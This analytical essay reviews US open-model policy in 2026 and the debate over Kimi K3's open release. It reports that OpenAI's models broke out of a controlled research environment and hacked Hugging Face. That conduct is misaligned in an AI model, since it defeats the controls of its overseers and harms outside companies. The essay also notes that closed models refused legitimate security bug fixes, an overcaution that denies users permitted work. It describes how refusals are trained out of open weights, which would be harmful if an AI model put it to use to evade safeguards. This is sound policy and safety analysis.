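The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan and found publicly verifiable progress on a majority of them by August 27, 2026. The plan's five actions on open models have a more mixed record.

NAIRR made the most progress. It began under Biden in January 2024 as a pilot with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). On September 1, 2026, the National Science Foundation fulfilled the third action by announcing a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with a partner in Texas. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) put the award at $35 million over five years.

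That comes to $7 million a year, which can pay for staff, training and a shared portal but not a leading open model, since SB 1047's threshold for an expensive training run was already $100 million in 2024. Lambert had warned in 2025 that spreading computing power thinly across universities would leave no group with enough to train a strong model.

Progress on the second action, more help from technology companies, is harder to judge. The NSF announcement says NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects, with more than 25 private-sector partners. About a year earlier, when the foundation invited bids to run the centre, CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported more than 400 research teams and 28 private-sector partners. The programme's reach has clearly grown, although the counts of teams and projects aren't directly comparable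 because a team can run several projects. The number of partners seems to have stayed about the same.

OSTP had apparently not published the new strategic plan for AI research by late October 2026. In September 2025, it and the White House budget office issued a memo on research priorities. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the memo made AI and quantum computing the top priorities for the 2027 budget year. Such memos guide agencies' yearly budget requests, so this one does not replace a long-term plan.

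The market for computing power has made even less progress. No federal agency appears to have announced a programme to develop spot or forward trading. NAIRR's expansion doesn't create such a market, because researchers apply for computing time and the programme allocates it without a market price.

NTIA seems not to have held its meetings on open models for small businesses either. In 2026 it cited the Action Plan when it redirected a wireless innovation fund and invited the public to a listening session, but the subject was AI in the radio equipment that connects phones to mobile networks. So the only one of the five actions that mentions open models appears to have produced nothing so far.

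## What do safety-minded critics say, and how well does Sacks answer them?

The critics who answer Sacks most directly on safety worry that people will use downloaded weights to get dangerous help that a closed service would refuse or detect, and that the harm will grow as models improve. They don't want to ban open models. Sacks usually replies that established companies are using fear to win rules that burden their rivals. He also says that AI doesn't set its own goals, which addresses the fear of AI acting on its own wishes but not the fear of criminals using it.

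### What developers give up when they publish weights

A developer can't recall released weights, so a mistaken release is permanent. A company that holds a model back for three months and finds nothing wrong has lost three months, but a company that releases the model and then learns that it gives real help with a biological weapon can do nothing about the copies. This is a good reason to test before release, but not to hold back a model that testers have found harmless. Supporters of open models accept that release is permanent. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from Nvidia and other companies, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Sacks values this permanence because it stops a government or a company from taking a model away.

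People who have a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did this to the company's own open model, gpt-oss, before its release. The altered copy refused almost none of their unsafe requests and was about as capable as before. Some open models need little altering. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reported that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to develop working attacks on flawed software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, so someone who removed them could get more help.

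Sacks replies that safeguards obstruct legitimate work. In July 2026 he pointed out that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Fable refused to fix, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Alex Stamos, a computer-security expert, answered that the companies had been forced into this trade-off by the Trump administration's own alarm, which Sacks had defended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, argued that a filter that must catch every attack will always block some harmless requests.

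Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of those while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones, or about ten legitimate requests for every malicious one. Sacks is right that this is a serious problem, especially for people who defend computer networks. But he seems to want American models to do whatever K3 will do, which includes helping attackers.

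A closed provider can watch how customers use its model. If someone spends a week probing a power company's network, the provider may notice the pattern and close the account, even if each request looked harmless. Nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. The industry letter replied that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models. This argument works best for software, where a defender can run the same model on the same code and repair the flaws it finds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that it holds for biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he warned that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

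### The marginal-risk test

These objections matter only if a release makes things worse than they would otherwise be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, uses the same marginal-risk test that NTIA applied in 2024. The hard part is estimating how much harm people would do without the release. Suppose a new open model is as capable as a closed one already on sale. Releasing it adds little risk if criminals can easily trick the closed model into helping them, but a lot if the closed model's provider stops most of them.

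OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough attempt by a developer to apply the test to its own model. Wallace and colleagues took the role of a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training tools to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

Extra training substantially improved the altered gpt-oss's biology scores, but it still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The extra training made little difference in hacking, and none of the models got through any simulated computer network without hints. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in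 biology, but usually not by much. On outside tests, it scored about three to five points above a DeepSeek model that could also search the web. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that it did not reach the High level.

The researchers didn't give rival open models the same hostile training, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. For the comparison with o3, they used a version that doesn't refuse biology questions, to represent the most an attacker could extract from the public one. This assumes the public model's safeguards are worthless. If they do work, the comparison makes an open release look safer than it is. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release.

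Even an accurate test can miss a gradual increase. Suppose each new open model is 5 percent more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the total is

1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63,

or 63 percent more. Wallace and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well. They also thought it possible that even small open models would reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

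The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends matching the amount of testing to a model's ability, with the most intensive testing before release for models stronger than the best closed ones and simplified checks for those well below them. Most startups and universities would have little to do, which partly answers Sacks's worry about rules that only large companies can afford. But the framework also notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

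### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can train away refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document that contained two or more such terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and return the harmless ones.

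The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo earlier safeguards. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. None of the defences tested survived an attack that combined further training with outside documents.

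OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss and found no clear effect on the model's ability in biology. The results are compatible, because half the documents on a topic may be enough to learn it. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, since a model that is good at ordinary programming already has most of the skills hacking requires.

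This research helps Sacks's case because it suggests that developers could make open models safer without closing them. But users can't easily tell whether a developer has filtered its data well, so someone would still need to test the model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. The model had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. "This is concerning," Sacks wrote on July 17. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. He argued that other countries wouldn't follow American rules.

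The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability within a week. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was stronger than earlier open models but well behind the best closed ones:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
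| Flaws turned into full control of the target program, out of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

An expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network attack. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

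Under the marginal-risk test, K3 moderately increased what people could do with open models. It's harder to say how much it added to what they could do with closed ones. The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers using the public versions would have faced them. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An attacker might therefore get more practical help from K3 than its lower scores suggest.

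Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret the release at about 10 percent, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2 percent. These are one commentator's guesses, but they show that a critic can worry about open weights without predicting disaster. He worried more about an open model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos, which he thought could combine many steps into an attack without human help. He expected such an open model by the end of the year unless China's government intervened.

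Dean Ball, who had drafted the Action Plan and had since joined OpenAI, took a similar view. He wrote that K3 made the world slightly more dangerous. He said he might accept its release, but that later models would cause harm people would notice. He suspected that some people liked open models because they were "effectively ungovernable". He also expected the administration to discourage use of Chinese models by creating legal uncertainty, for example with an official warning about hidden backdoors.

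Sacks replied that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). Mowshowitz objected that Ball was predicting what officials would do, not asking them to do it. Ball's wording left some room for Sacks's reading, because he called legal uncertainty the administration's "best strategy". Ball's employer also stood to gain. But Sacks's reply concerned Ball's motives and didn't address whether stronger open models would be dangerous.

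Officials in Washington were discussing restrictions for reasons that had little to do with misuse. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence, but officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped the effort. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic of Sacks, sympathised with him for having to resist such proposals.

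The complaint about distillation concerns copying, and would still apply if Moonshot had kept its weights secret. Fears of backdoors or of Chinese power depend on who made the model. The risk of misuse doesn't depend on copying or on who made the model, because a criminal could do as much with an equally capable American one. The issues do overlap, because distillation may help developers build dangerous models sooner, and if they then publish the weights, more people could misuse them.

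Nvidia's letter appeared on July 24. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Many had a commercial interest in open models, as does Nvidia, which sells chips to run them. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's signature counts against Sacks's claim that the closed laboratories wanted their open rivals removed, although signing a letter commits a company to little.

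On July 27, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses aren't the ones likely to misuse them. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

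Sacks, Amodei, Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about the risks, but none of them favoured a ban. Sacks was right that American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without such an agreement, American rules would reduce only the risk from American models.

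### Are the critics seeking regulatory capture?

Sacks has better grounds for suspicion of Anthropic's own proposals. In June 2026, the company suggested giving the government power to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. Officials could use such a law to stop the release of an open model that competed with Anthropic's products, though it wouldn't ban open models as a category. Developers of open models would also find some tests harder to pass, because they couldn't rely on monitoring their users.

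Sacks and Amodei argued about this in August, as Kahn (2026) recounted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Amodei said Anthropic tried to support rules that burdened leading companies and exempted smaller ones. Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He said Amodei thought advanced AI was "too powerful to distribute", while he himself thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

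Kahn replied that San Francisco has food-safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, so regulation needn't destroy competition. The comparison has limits, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading model. Sacks's warning about queues is reasonable, but UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on K3 seven days after its release, which suggests that governments can learn something useful quickly. They ran only a few tests, all on hacking, so a full review would take longer.

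Exempting all open models would satisfy Sacks but leave a large gap in the law. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz argued that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if anyone may publish any model as long as it is open. Exempting only less capable models would protect small developers without creating that gap.

Whatever Anthropic's motives, the evidence about misuse doesn't come only from companies that would benefit from restrictions. *Deep Ignorance* has co-authors from EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, and CAISI is part of the government Sacks served. Sacks could fairly use the evidence to argue that present risks are modest, but his charge of regulatory capture doesn't rebut it.

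In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The network summarised his position in the headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Leaving safety to developers is easier to defend for closed models, which the developer can correct after release, than for open models, whose safety depends almost entirely on what the developer does beforehand. Mowshowitz found almost nothing about risks or safeguards in Moonshot's technical announcement of K3.

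### His doubts about automated research

Sacks's confidence also depends on how fast AI improves. In November 2025, he doubted that AI would soon automate AI research. If it did, models could help build better models, and governments would have less time to prepare for each new level of ability.

A year later, his doubts looked weaker. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

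OpenAI reported later that month, in *Research acceleration*, that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Sacks was therefore right to the extent that AI had not replaced human researchers, but it was already speeding up their work considerably. If open models continue to trail closed ones by a few months, they too will improve faster.

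His claim that AI sets no goals of its own is harder to test, but it offers less reassurance than it seems to, because a person may choose the goal while the model chooses the steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open weights for download. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and introduced closer monitoring and stricter limits on internet access. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled, but it couldn't have imposed the same measures on people running downloaded copies.
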